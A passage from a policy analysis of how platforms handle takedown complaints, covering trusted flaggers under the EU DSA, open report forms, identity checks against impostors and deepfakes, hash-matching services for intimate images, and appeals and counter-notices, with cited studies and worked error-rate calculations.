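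A platform could process notices faster for bulk senders that prove who they are, name the client behind each notice and accept random audits. The audits can be small. If 1% of a sender's links are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong link, whether the sender filed ten thousand links or ten million. At five minutes a link, one reviewer can check the sample in 25 hours. The platform could charge the sender for this time and stop the faster processing if the error rate is too high.

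The audit should count dead links separately from wrong ones, because a dead link wastes a reviewer's time, while a complaint about a lawful news article can hide the article from readers. A sender with many dead links needs a stricter rate limit, but a sender with even a few wrong links may need to lose automatic removal of the pages it reports.

Audits are much better at detecting careless errors than deliberate false claims. A reputation firm could hide one false notice for a paying client among 9,999 correct ones about pirated films, and a random sample of 300 notices would have only a 3% chance of including it. The platform therefore still has to review unusual notices, such as a film company's claim against a newspaper, even when the sender has a good record.

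These rules would mainly burden small senders. A photographers' association that sends 200 notices a year cannot spread the cost of identity checks and audits over millions of notices, as a large anti-piracy company can. The association could avoid the cost of audits by continuing to use the ordinary form.

### Trusted flaggers in the EU

The DSA's trusted flaggers are the closest existing equivalent to verified senders with public oversight. A company or charity applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator in the EU country where it is based. If it meets the criteria of expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy, it receives a status that is valid across the EU within its area of expertise. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), says it grants the status for a set period, then reviews it before deciding whether to renew it.

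Trusted flaggers can also lose their status. When a platform has evidence that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, Article 22 requires the platform to pass that evidence to the regulator that approved the flagger. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the status until the investigation ends. If the flagger no longer meets the conditions, the regulator must revoke the status after giving the flagger a chance to respond.

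The law therefore relies on platforms to complain about bad flaggers. A platform that accepts nearly everything a flagger sends, out of caution or to save time, will have little evidence to pass on. The flagger's annual report will also look good, because it records what platforms did with the notices, not whether they were right. Independently reviewing a sample of accepted notices would be a better test.

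Trusted flaggers that are independent of platforms may still depend on clients. The European Commission's list includes anti-piracy companies such as Kopjra in Italy and Axghouse in Estonia. Trusted flaggers must work accurately and objectively, but unlike a child protection hotline, a firm whose customers want material removed has a commercial reason to send doubtful notices.

Many privileged channels have no public oversight of this kind. A Commission study of May 2026 identified 47 voluntary schemes, of which platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and government bodies 4 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). YouTube's Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme are examples. The schemes often chose members by reputation, so a well-known organisation can have fast access to a platform without having met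 the legal tests, and the DSA's suspension rules do not apply to it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026), published with the study, covers how regulators should award, suspend and revoke trusted flagger status, how platforms should prioritize notices, and what flaggers should include in their annual reports. Jahangir describes the most contested passage, paragraph 31, which recommends that authorities with the power to order removals should not also be trusted flaggers. One example of good practice in the draft is a regulator refusing the status to a market surveillance authority that can issue such orders. A department of a public authority could still qualify if it is sufficiently autonomous and does not have this power itself.

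Critics say the plan to make Frontex a trusted flagger contradicts this advice. The advice's wording may not strictly cover Frontex, which would only ask national authorities to issue orders. The guidelines would not be binding anyway, and the Commission had not yet adopted the final version in mid-November 2026.

Trusted flaggers can help people who would struggle to report alone. The Irish regulator says a flagger that learns of illegal content in its area is responsible for reporting it. A false complainant could also go to a flagger, so the flagger has to check what people tell it. Checking takes a lot of work. Women, Action, and the Media received about five reports for every case it forwarded to Twitter.

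Trusted flaggers submit about 0.1% of all notices to very large platforms, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group. Even if all of those notices were accurate, platforms would still need another way to judge the remaining 99.9%.

### The case for an open form

Any limit strict enough to stop every false complainant will also stop some victims, so at least one form should stay open to everyone, with no account, fee or record of earlier reports required. This form will attract the most abuse, as YouTube's webform does, but 86% of the requests that webform received in late 2023 still led to a removal.

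In that half-year, YouTube's reviewers caught about 94,000 abusive requests made through the webform, while about 1.3 million requests led to a removal. Closing the form would have saved reviewers the work of rejecting the 94,000, but the main benefit would have been preventing the false claims they missed. Even if one removal in ten came from a false claim, an invented and probably high figure, closing the form would have blocked nine justified removals for each wrongful one it prevented. Some honest owners would have found another route, but so would some abusers.

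An open form also lets people earn access to stronger reporting tools. YouTube decides who gets this access largely from their webform requests. Without the form, applicants would have to show their reliability in some other way, which would favour large companies and established charities.

A platform can reasonably limit how much a single report through the open form can do. YouTube's webform lets the sender ask YouTube to block future copies of a removed video, so a false claim that succeeds can also stop the real owner from uploading the video again. For copyright claims, the platform could wait to block copies until the uploader has a chance to respond. The same delay would be cruel for intimate images, since each new copy repeats the harm.

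If a platform gives priority to trusted flaggers and verified companies without hiring more reviewers, reports the public files through the open form wait longer, so the platform should reserve some reviewers for them.

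## Checking identity and evidence without turning victims away

A form that anyone can use will attract impostors, so a platform has to decide how much proof to ask for. If it asks for too little, a stranger can get a woman's pictures removed by claiming to be her, but strict requirements turn away victims who have no passport or are afraid to tell a company where they live. For many complaints, though, the platform does not need to know who the sender is.

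### When the content settles the claim

A reviewer can recognise a threat from the post itself, so it makes little difference who reported it. In a copyright dispute, the sender's identity can matter but still prove very little. Even a genuine passport from the man who said he had closed Monitori's YouTube channel would not have shown who made the videos.

| Claim | What the content and the platform's records can show | What the sender's identity adds |
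|---|---|---|
| Threat | Usually everything the reviewer needs | Almost nothing |
| Copied article or video | Whether the two works match, and often which came first | Whether the sender is the author or acts for the author |
| Fake account | Which account is older, and which one real friends talk to | Whether the sender is the person portrayed |
| Intimate image of an adult | Whether the image is intimate, and sometimes a caption that reveals the abuse | Whether the sender is the person shown, but not whether that person agreed |
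| Defamation | Whether the post makes a factual accusation | Whether the accusation is about the sender, but not whether it is true |

A platform that bans all nudity can remove an intimate picture no matter who reports it. Identity checks are most useful on platforms that allow adult content, because a picture rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

Checking the content requires nothing from honest people and collects no data about the sender, so platforms should do it first. They should ask for proof of identity only if it could change the decision.

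### Requests in another person's name

The best-known test of identity checks used requests for personal data, not content reports. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and it normally has a month to answer. The organisation is in much the same position as a platform that receives a takedown notice. It can be fined for refusing a genuine request, and it may know only the sender's name and email address.

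In *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019), Pavur posed as Knerr, with her consent but without her help, and asked more than 150 organisations for her personal data. He used a new email account that resembled her name and started with only public information about her. Of the organisations that held data about her, about a quarter sent it without checking who was asking. Another 15% asked for proof that the researchers thought an impostor could easily steal or forge, and about 40% asked for stronger proof. The replies included her full US Social Security number and leaked passwords that still worked on at least ten online accounts. About 3% of the organisations misread the letter as a deletion request and deleted her account without further checks, much as a platform might act on a false complaint.

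Some organisations asked for strong proof and then accepted weaker evidence. A rail company asked for a copy of a passport but accepted a postmarked envelope. A games company stopped requiring a login after the researchers claimed to have forgotten the password.

The study had only one victim and chose its organisations informally, so its percentages may not hold more widely. A follow-up, *GDPR* (2020), found 19 of 51 websites vulnerable to requests from a fake email address.

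A newer test found companies asking for too much proof as well as too little. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues invented two people and wrote in their names to California-registered data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. In late 2025 the invented man asked 322 brokers to delete his data, and the invented woman asked 358 to stop selling hers. California requires brokers to verify identity before deleting data but forbids them to verify it when someone only wants the sales to stop. Even so, 22% of brokers tried to verify the woman's identity, while 2.5% told the man they had deleted his data, though he did not exist. In early 2026 the state fined the carmaker Ford $375,703 for demanding too much verification from people who wanted to opt out.

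Platforms could copy the principle behind California's rule. A false request to stop selling someone's data does little harm, but a false deletion request can destroy data its owner wants to keep, so it makes sense to ask for more proof before deleting. Similarly, a platform can hide a comment on very little proof but should require much more before closing a ten-year-old account.

### What each check collects and whom it excludes

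| Check | Data it collects | Who may fail or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A name, sometimes an address | People afraid to put their legal name on a form |
| Confirmed email or phone | An address or a number | People whose partner reads their messages |
| Link to an established account | Proof that the sender controls the account | People who never had one, or whose abuser has locked them out |
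| Identity document | Name, birth date, photograph, often a home address | Many minors, undocumented migrants, people who fled home without their papers |
| Live selfie | Video of the sender's face | People without a decent camera, some disabled people, people who cannot bear to film themselves after abuse |
| Face match with the reported image | A face linked to an intimate picture | People whose face the picture does not show |
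| Vouching by a helpline or lawyer | The victim's story, which the helpline or lawyer can keep from the platform | People with no helpline in their language and no money for a lawyer |
| Credential that proves one fact | A document, which goes to a checking company instead of the platform | People without the document behind the credential |

### Statements, codes and old accounts

A signed statement stops few determined liars. Pavur and Knerr counted a sworn statement among the proofs that an impostor could easily fake, even without AI. Its main value comes later, when a court or the platform can hold a specific false statement against the sender. Requiring a named employee to sign may also make careless bulk senders more cautious. Stronger versions quickly become a burden. One data broker demanded a notarised request, according to *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*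 (2025), although California forbids this unless the business pays the notary.

Clicking a link in a confirmation email proves that whoever sent the complaint controls the inbox, but not that the inbox belongs to the person named in the complaint. The address that Pavur and Knerr created in Knerr's name would have passed this test. A code sent to a phone is a little harder to pass in bulk because the sender needs many phone numbers.

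The check becomes much stronger if the platform uses an address it had before the dispute. In the 2019 experiment, the most common strong proof was a message from the email account the customer had originally registered, or a login to the customer's existing account. Both suit the organisation's relationship with the customer and require no new documents.

An old account also helps when somebody reports a fake profile. If a woman can log in to an account that has carried her name, friends and photos for eight years, she has good evidence that a profile created last week is an imitation. AI can produce eight years of photos in an afternoon, but it cannot change the dates in the platform's own records. Attackers can still steal or buy old accounts, and a former partner may know her password.

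Platforms should count an established account in a complainant's favour but should not hold the lack of one against her, since the Take It Down Act also protects people without accounts.

### Identity documents

Forged documents were cheap before AI image tools became widespread, and they are easy to get now. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes OnlyFake, an underground service that sold images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000.

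Das and colleagues also tested whether publicly available software could detect forgeries. They made 140 fake identity cards with generative editing tools, printed them on plastic and photographed each one with four devices, then added 136 images of genuine documents. None of the nine systems was reliable enough to use alone. At its normal setting, OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 37% of the forgeries and rejected 6% of the genuine documents. When the researchers adjusted the systems to let through only 1% of forgeries, every system rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents.

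Commercial systems may do better, since Das and colleagues note that models trained on companies' private document collections have beaten those trained on public data. Leading forgery detectors also struggled with an earlier test collection, *FantasyID* (2025), this time on cards that its creators had altered digitally.

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) argues that people may overestimate the risk of AI-forged documents. He found that popular image generators copy the general look of a document but not the inks, textures and printing methods that experts examine. He also suspects that services such as OnlyFake mostly paste new details into ready-made templates and use AI only for small parts of the job. His study relies on expert judgment of selected examples and does not measure how often forgeries pass.

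Both findings can be true, because an expert with time to inspect a document will catch things that a content reviewer will miss in a compressed photograph. Vinogradov's result is therefore more reassuring for a border post than for a social network. If most forgeries are made from templates, better detection of AI images will not stop them.

Forged text on identity cards is also much more convincing in some scripts than in others. In 200 attempts to edit the text on cards, Das and colleagues produced believable results in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. A reviewer who reads Bengali could catch fakes that other reviewers might miss.

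The chip in a modern passport offers better protection because it carries cryptographic proof that a picture cannot imitate. But reading it requires suitable equipment, and many older or poorer people have no document with a chip. Criminals can also relay the signal from someone else's genuine chip.

Even a perfect document check has two weaknesses. A violent partner who lived with the victim may have a copy of her real passport, so the person with the strongest motive to impersonate her may also find it easiest. The platform also has to store, or at least handle, the copies it receives. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Authentication for Data Subject Rights Enforcement* (2024) warns that asking for copies of identity documents conflicts with the principle of collecting as little data as possible, and that a thief could use the copies to impersonate the people they identify.

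### Live selfies

A live selfie is meant to show that the person holding the document is the person in its photograph. One program compares the two faces, and another checks whether the video shows a live person. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) explains how an impostor can attack both checks at once with a live deepfake made from the photograph in the victim's document.

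Many services therefore ask the user to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face, because fake faces tend to show flaws when they move. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method with six volunteers and two freely available face-swapping tools. The detection system caught 70 of 72 attacks but also rejected four of 36 genuine sessions. When people sat still, the software scored a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session 88% of the time. Averaging its scores over the gestures raised this to 99%.

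Not every gesture helped. Covering the face with a hand made one of the two tools harder to detect than sitting still did, possibly because the tool has a feature that keeps hands in front of the fake face. Attackers also took longer to complete the gestures, with a median of 4.0 seconds for one tool and 3.6 for the other, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. A platform that treated slowness as suspicious would also flag people with arthritis or an old phone.

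The study had only six volunteers, all from the same broad ethnic group. It also left out sessions that timed out, so the system may fail more honest people than reported. Products already in use may be easier to fool. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found that faked camera input often got past the selfie age checks that adult websites use in Europe.

### Matching the complainant to the picture

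When someone reports an intimate image, a platform can ask for a live selfie instead of a passport and compare it with the image. The selfie is more relevant because the platform needs to know whether the complainant is the person in the picture, and doesn't particularly need their name. This check helps people without identity documents, and it would stop a false complainant who had not prepared a fake face.

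A face match would not reliably stop a prepared impostor. According to Firc and colleagues, a single public photograph is enough to run a live face swap on an ordinary gaming computer, and anyone who wants Dana's pictures removed already has photographs of her. A match also doesn't show whether Dana consented to the pictures. Her face would still match if she had agreed to them and later fallen out with her publisher.

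A leak of this data would seriously harm victims because it would link a new video of each person to the picture she wanted removed. The platform should delete the selfie and the face measurements as soon as it no longer needs them for the decision or an appeal. It should also offer another way to verify people whose pictures don't show their face.

### Vouching by helplines and lawyers

A helpline can talk to a victim at length, read the abuser's messages and then write to the platform in its own name. The platform gets a complaint from an organisation it knows, and the victim does not have to send the platform her documents. A long conversation is probably harder to fake than a single upload, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well helplines detect impostors.

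Some victims need a representative. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the example of a child's parent or guardian. A platform can reasonably ask a representative for more proof than it asks of the victim, although the Take It Down Act does not require this extra proof.

The platform should also check that the lawyer or helpline exists. Commonwealth Legal, the fictitious law firm whose lawyers had AI-generated faces, could have vouched for any complainant. A reviewer can look up a lawyer in the official register and call the number listed there instead of the one in the complaint. This takes a few minutes and does not burden the victim.

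### Proving one fact without giving a name

Report Remove, a British service for people under 18 whose sexual images are online, shows how to check a fact about someone, such as their age, without collecting their name. Childline, a helpline for children, runs it with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets child sexual abuse images taken down, and Yoti, a company that verifies age. Childline's *Report Remove* explains that people aged 13 or over can show Yoti an identity document, and may also have to take a selfie. Yoti then tells Childline only whether the person is over or under 18. Childline passes the age range and a case number to IWF, where the young person uploads the picture or gives a link to it. Neither Yoti nor IWF sees both the document and the picture.

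A young person who has no document, or would rather not use one, can still report. IWF can then remove the picture from most sites, but not all, because it can send some notices only after confirming that the picture shows a child. For the remaining sites, it may pass the link to SWGfL, a British online safety charity that can send notices without proof of age. IWF analysts also assess the picture, treating AI-made fakes as if they were real, so the victim does not have to prove how the image was made.

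The same idea could work for adults. Pavur and Knerr suggested that a government service could check a person's identity and give companies a yes or no. But if a forged passport fools the company doing the check, every platform that trusts the resulting credential will be fooled too. The credential also has to prove the fact that the decision depends on. Proof that someone is under 18 helps IWF decide what the law allows, but a platform trying to decide whether a complainant is the woman in a picture gets no help from proof that she is over 18.

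Even this kind of system can collect more than users expect. Childline says Yoti may use selfies from its app to improve its age-estimation software unless the user opts out.

### How StopNCII matches images without seeing them

StopNCII, which SWGfL developed with Meta, helps adults stop their intimate images from spreading. It does this without identity checks or uploads. Its *FAQ* and *How StopNCII.org Works* describe the process:

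1. A person chooses an intimate image or video of themselves on their own device.
2. Software on the device turns the file into a hash, and only the hash goes to StopNCII.
3. The person receives a case number and a PIN, with which they can follow or withdraw the case. StopNCII does not ask for a name, email address or phone number.
4. StopNCII sends the hash to its partners, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and OnlyFans.
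5. The partners compare the hash with the images on their services. If they find a match, they check it against their own policies and decide whether to remove it.

StopNCII does not check whether the user is in the image, is an adult or agreed to its publication. It has only the image's hash, so it cannot tell whether the image is intimate. It relies on users to meet its conditions. Partners can catch some misuse when they review a match. If someone submits a politician's campaign photograph, the reviewer will see that the politician is fully dressed and leave the photograph up.

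The review is less helpful when the image is a lawful nude, because the reviewer cannot tell whether the person in it submitted it. If Dana's former manager submitted hashes of her pictures, a partner could remove the pictures unless it first checked its own records of her identity and consent. A partner should give a match much more weight when the account is new and anonymous and has a single nude picture.

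The service also misses genuine abuse. Cropping a picture or adding a filter can prevent a match, and for videos StopNCII uses a type of hash that changes completely after any change to the file. The service does not cover encrypted messages or websites that are not partners. Victims also need a copy of the image, which they may not have if their abuser filmed them secretly. StopNCII does not allow people to submit images on someone else's behalf, which excludes some victims who need help, and it has no way to enforce this rule against people who lie.

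Despite the missing checks, the design is probably right for its purpose. A StopNCII case alerts a partner to look at a matching image but does not prove that the image is abusive, and the partner should decide how much proof it needs before acting. If a partner removed every match automatically, an unchecked statement would be enough to remove an image from its whole service.

### Why people give up

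Researchers know more about why people abandon reports than about how many do. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, written with the nonprofit Meedan, draws on interviews with nearly two dozen writers, creators and experts, and on tests of the reporting forms of five large platforms. People did not know how many steps remained, could not explain the context and often never learned the outcome. Two participants accidentally submitted a report because they did not realise they were on the last step. Victims of a coordinated attack had to report dozens or hundreds of messages one by one.

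Azmina Dhrodia, an expert on technology and human rights, told the researchers that people who constantly feel they are wasting their time "are just going to stop reporting". An identity check makes this worse, because victims must share something private before they have any reason to trust that the platform will act. The interviews are several years old and mostly concern harassment, so we cannot tell from them how much an identity check increases dropout.

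Requests to data brokers give some idea of the effort involved. In the 2025 study, a researcher asked 454 brokers for her own data and supplied whatever proof they requested. Forty-five wanted sensitive information such as a Social Security number, an identity document or a selfie, and 195 never answered. Van Kempen and colleagues later spent about 25 hours on their 322 deletion requests. They gave up on another 85 brokers that demanded information they could not or would not invent.

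California has since opened a portal where residents can send all registered brokers a single request. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, and by mid-November it was too early to tell how well the portal worked. A similar portal could help a victim whose pictures are on a dozen websites, since she would have to prove her identity only once.

Report Remove provides the best evidence on identity documents. When it opened in June 2021, everyone aged 13 or over had to verify their age with a document, and IWF processed 110 reports by the end of the year. Yoti's *Protecting children online* says the earlier practice of asking young people for passport scans had made them afraid to ask for help, although Yoti sells the alternative. The document is now optional. IWF's *Reporting services for children* counts 792 reports in 2023, more than four times as many as in 2022,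 and IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* says it acted on 1,175 in 2025.

IWF does not say that relaxing the rule caused the growth. Publicity and a rise in blackmail over sexual images could also explain it, and about a quarter of the 2023 reports mentioned such blackmail. But IWF acted on 64% of reports in 2023, up from about 54% in 2022, so the extra reports were not mostly useless. This is what one would expect if analysts screened out invalid reports mainly by examining the picture, not the document.

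### Checking everyone or only suspicious complaints

A platform can ask everyone for proof, or it can use a step-up check, which asks for extra verification only when a complaint shows warning signs. As an invented example, suppose 60 of 1,000 complaints are false. An identity check stops 80% of the false complaints it is used on, but it also stops 10% of the genuine ones, because some victims fail it and others give up. Warning signs appear in 70% of the false complaints and 10% of the genuine ones.

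| Who has to pass the check | False complaints stopped (of 60) | Genuine complaints lost (of 940) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48 | 94 |
| Only complaints with warning signs | 34 | 9 |

Checking everyone stops 14 more false complaints but loses 85 more genuine ones, or about six for each extra false complaint it stops.

Either check is worthwhile only if false complaints are common enough. If *f* is the share of complaints that are false, checking everyone stops false complaints amounting to 0.8 × *f* of the total and loses genuine ones amounting to 0.1 × (1 − *f*). If both errors are equally harmful, the check breaks even when *f* is one-ninth, or about 11%. If losing a genuine complaint is *k* times as harmful as letting a false one succeed, the break-even point is *k* / (*k* + 8) for checking everyone and *k* / (*k* + 56) for the step-up check.

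| Harm of losing a genuine complaint, compared with letting a false one succeed | Break-even share of false complaints, checking everyone | Break-even share, step-up check |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Equal | 11% | 1.8% |
| Five times | 38% | 8% |
| Ten times | 56% | 15% |

When 6% of complaints are false, checking everyone is worthwhile only if losing a genuine complaint does at most about half as much harm as letting a false one succeed. That could be true of copyright claims against news outlets in the week before an election, but it is hard to believe of intimate images. If leaving a victim's picture online is five times as harmful as wrongly removing a lawful one, even the step-up check does more harm than good at that rate. The platform would do better to remove the picture first and check the complainant afterwards.

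The calculation assumes that every false complaint would succeed without the check. If reviewers would have rejected half of them anyway, the check prevents only half as many wrongful removals. When the harms are equal, this raises the break-even point for checking everyone from 11% to 20%.

The next table replaces the invented error rates with real ones from tests by Das and colleagues and by Firc and colleagues. It uses the same 1,000 complaints, with everyone checked, and assumes that every false complainant uses a forged card or a fake face and that every genuine complainant has a document and a camera.

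| Check | False complaints stopped (of 60) | Genuine complaints lost (of 940) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 examining identity cards, normal setting | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-5 set to let through 1% of forgeries | 59 | 735 |
| Live selfie with gestures | 58 | 104 |

None of these checks would be worth applying to everyone at a 6% rate with equal harms, even though the assumptions favour them. A false complainant who uses his own name and a real passport would pass all three.

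### Choosing the warning signs

A step-up check depends heavily on the warning signs that trigger it. The useful signs concern the claim, such as a representative who offers no proof of authority, a supposed original that is newer than the alleged copy, a sender who claims to be several different people, or a target whose identity and consent the platform already has on file. The reporter's record can help too, as long as the platform does not automatically treat newcomers as suspicious.

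A new email address, a hidden location and a refusal to give a phone number are poor signs that a complaint is false, because a woman hiding from a violent partner may show all three. Suppose 50 of the 940 genuine complaints come from people in her position, signs like these send 40 of them to the check, and half of those 40 give up. Even if the total number of genuine complaints checked stays at 94, the platform would lose about 25 instead of 9, and 20 of the 25 would come from people in hiding. Platforms should look at who fails the check as well as how many, because an acceptable average can conceal a very bad result for one group.

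Attackers will learn to avoid the signs. If only 35% of false complaints showed them, the check would stop 17 false complaints instead of 34 and still lose 9 genuine ones. This is another reason to rely on facts that a false complainant cannot easily change, such as the platform's records of when each post appeared.

When a complaint does need more proof, the platform should let the sender choose from several kinds, such as logging in to an old account, asking a helpline to write, or showing a passport to a separate checking company. The options should be about equally strong, or impostors will pick the weakest. Pavur and Knerr, for example, persuaded a rail company to accept an envelope instead of a passport. Someone who cannot provide any of these proofs should still get a review of the content. If the reviewer remains unsure, the platform should take a smaller immediate step, such as hiding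 one post while leaving the account open.

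## Appeals, restoration and penalties for false claims

Hiding one post while leaving the account open limits the damage if the complaint turns out to be false. Some false complaints will pass every check, so platforms also need to undo their mistakes quickly and, where they can, penalize the people who lied.

### Before a decision is final

A platform can warn the uploader and wait for an answer before removing content. Press Gazette could have shown in one email that its story had nothing in common with The Verge's. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required the largest platforms to explain why before they restrict a news outlet's content for breaking the platform's rules, and normally to allow 24 hours for a reply. They must also give priority to outlets' appeals. The duty to give warning does not cover content that a platform removes as illegal, so it would probably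 not help against a false copyright notice.

Outlets qualify by declaring, among other things, that they are editorially independent, and a platform can reject the declaration. Platforms need to check these declarations because the Bolivian network that Meta removed ran Pages posing as independent news outlets.

For an intimate image, a warning is the wrong first step. It keeps the picture online for longer and may tell an abuser that the victim has found it. The platform should hide the picture, then ask questions. Whether to hide other content during a review depends on which mistake costs more. Let *h* be the harm of leaving up content that deserves removal for a day, *g* the harm of hiding lawful content for a day, and *f* the share of complaints that are false. Hiding first does less harm when

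(1 − f) × h > f × g

which is the same as

f < h / (h + g)

| Example | *h* compared with *g* (invented) | Hide first if the share of false complaints is below |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image | Ten times | 91% |
| Insulting comment | Equal | 50% |
| News report in the week before an election | One-fifth | 17% |

The length of the review cancels out. Faster reviewers reduce the harm of either choice without changing which one is better.

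Platforms can delay strikes for almost any kind of complaint, including complaints about intimate images, because the victim benefits from the picture's removal and gains little from a strike against the uploader. However, accounts that keep posting such pictures need faster action.

When someone complains that a YouTube video contains an AI-made copy of their face or voice, the claim can block the video completely but carries no strike, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026). In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds for disputing these claims: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, the recording is genuine, or the person does not appear in it. The third ground would help someone whose authentic footage a politician dismisses as a deepfake. YouTube did not say how long its reviewers would take.

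YouTube lets a claimant in a Content ID copyright dispute delay the video's removal by seven days. During that week, the uploader can avoid a strike by deleting the video or dropping the appeal. The delay gives the uploader no new way to show that the claim is false, and a claimant who wants to destroy a channel will choose immediate removal.

A better rule would count a strike only after the uploader has had time to contest it and a person has rejected any appeal. In the earlier invented example, false reports about 100 posts had about a one in three chance of causing three strikes. If the target contests every wrongful strike in time and wins four out of five appeals, that chance falls below 1%. The rule doesn't help a target who misses the deadline because they are ill, in prison or unaware of the notification.

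People like Emma, the Dutch teenager who lost her Instagram account after recovering it several times, need protection that lasts. For example, after two reversed removals, a platform could require a senior reviewer to approve any further action against the account. A harasser could try to get the same protection by falsely reporting himself from throwaway accounts, so it should change who reviews complaints and how soon, but not how strictly they apply the rules.

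### How a DMCA counter-notice works

A claimant who receives a counter-notice has to go to court to keep the material offline. YouTube restores the video if the claimant doesn't do so within 10 business days. It may accept another legal step instead, such as a complaint to the Copyright Claims Board, a US tribunal for small copyright disputes.

Suppose a false claim takes down a video on a Friday, the uploader sends a counter-notice on Monday, and YouTube forwards it on Wednesday. If the claimant does nothing, the 10 business days end two weeks later, 19 days after the removal.

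YouTube checks whether a counter-notice is complete and clearly explains the uploader's right to use the material, but says it cannot determine who owns a work. In the second half of 2023, uploaders sent counter-notices after 7.5% of removals requested through the public webform, 1.8% of those through the Copyright Match Tool and 1.5% of those through the Enterprise Webform. YouTube forwarded 21.4% of all these counter-notices to the claimant and refused 75.8%.

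The webform led to about 1.3 million removals in that half-year, so uploaders sent roughly 97,000 counter-notices. If YouTube forwarded the usual share, about 21,000 reached a claimant, or 16 for every 1,000 removals.

Some of YouTube's refusals of counter-notices are easy to defend. It gives the examples of a person who thought crediting the copyright owner was enough and a counter-notice with no address. But it also refused both of Samantha Shokin's counter-notices about her own recording.

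The counter-notices that YouTube forwards rarely lead to a lawsuit. YouTube says that fewer than 1% of those submitted did, which means fewer than one in 20 of those forwarded. It gives this figure in its account of Content ID, so the figure may not cover the webform. An honest uploader is therefore more likely to have a counter-notice rejected by YouTube than to be sued.

In 2025, YouTube uploaders contested 9.9% of webform removals with just over 267,000 counter-notices, according to TorrentFreak. That is about 133,000 per half-year, over a third more than the estimate for late 2023. The rise could be due to more false claims, uploaders knowing their rights better, or chatbots helping them write counter-notices. TorrentFreak does not give the share of counter-notices that YouTube forwarded.

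Counter-notices can be false too. According to *Online Platform Anti-Piracy Report 2025*, pirates whose links Google removes file a counter-notice and get the link back when the copyright owner does nothing for 10 business days. This claim comes from the anti-piracy industry, which has an interest in the matter, but it is plausible. A photographer cannot afford a federal lawsuit over every stolen picture, so a pirate who lies may win by default, just as a false complainant does when an uploader doesn't respond.

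### Why most uploaders do not contest removals

EFF argued in an article from about 2014 that a low number of counter-notices does not show that few removals are wrong. At the time, Automattic had received 44 counter-notices against 3,630 takedown notices. EFF blamed the low number on a confusing procedure and the requirement to accept being sued in federal court. Uploaders also fear the damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and the cost of defending even a case they would win.

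Anonymous critics such as Kigogo in Tanzania have a stronger reason, because the claimant would receive their name and address.

A host can avoid this by restoring the material on its own judgment, without a counter-notice. It then gives up its safe harbour for that item, but if the claim is plainly false, it can't be liable because there is no infringement. It risks liability only when it might have misjudged the claim. YouTube restores some videos outside the counter-notice procedure, though it doesn't say how many.

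Creators who earn a living on YouTube have further reasons not to dispute claims. In a response to YouTube's figures for early 2021, EFF reported that these creators fear a Content ID dispute will lead to a formal removal request, then a strike, then the loss of their channel. Chris Person, who had already rebuilt his channel of video game clips once, said he would do anything to avoid rebuilding it again. A music reviewer accepted every claim and lost most or all of the income from the videos.

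YouTube's own figures show that uploaders rarely appeal when their disputes are rejected. An uploader's first dispute over a Content ID claim goes to the claimant, who can reinstate the claim. Claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes over claims made in late 2023. Uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections, although they won 54% of all appeals. In 2025 they won 75%, according to TorrentFreak. The uploaders who gave up probably had weaker cases on average, so many would have lost, but at least some dropped good cases.

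### Appeals under the DSA

An uploader who appeals under the DSA deals with the platform and does not have to give the complainant an address or agree to a lawsuit. The appeal begins with the platform's statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the platform must state the facts, the rule and, if relevant, where the restriction applies and for how long.

Many statements of reasons seem to fall short. The German regulator received 3,321 submissions through its complaint portal in 2025, and 2,033 of them concerned possible breaches of the DSA. Users mainly criticised inadequate reasons for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. People who report content have similar trouble. In a comparison of DSA audits by the consultancy KPMG, 43% of the audits gave a negative opinion on whether platforms told the sender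 of a notice about the decision in time and explained how to contest it.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). TikTok's statement that it restored fewer than 5% of removed videos is compatible with this, since TikTok counted all removals and the Commission counted only appealed decisions. Neither figure measures false complaints, because platforms also remove a great deal that nobody reported.

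Users can then go to an independent dispute body, usually for free. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the largest published set of results. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the Centre with other bodies, including User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work.

| Cases | Period | Number | Platform's decision reversed or rejected |
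|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeals (European Commission) | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Outside bodies, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Removed content (Appeals Centre Europe) | April 2025–March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left up (Appeals Centre Europe) | April 2025–March 2026 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
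| Suspended accounts (Appeals Centre Europe) | April 2025–March 2026 | Under 150 | 35% |

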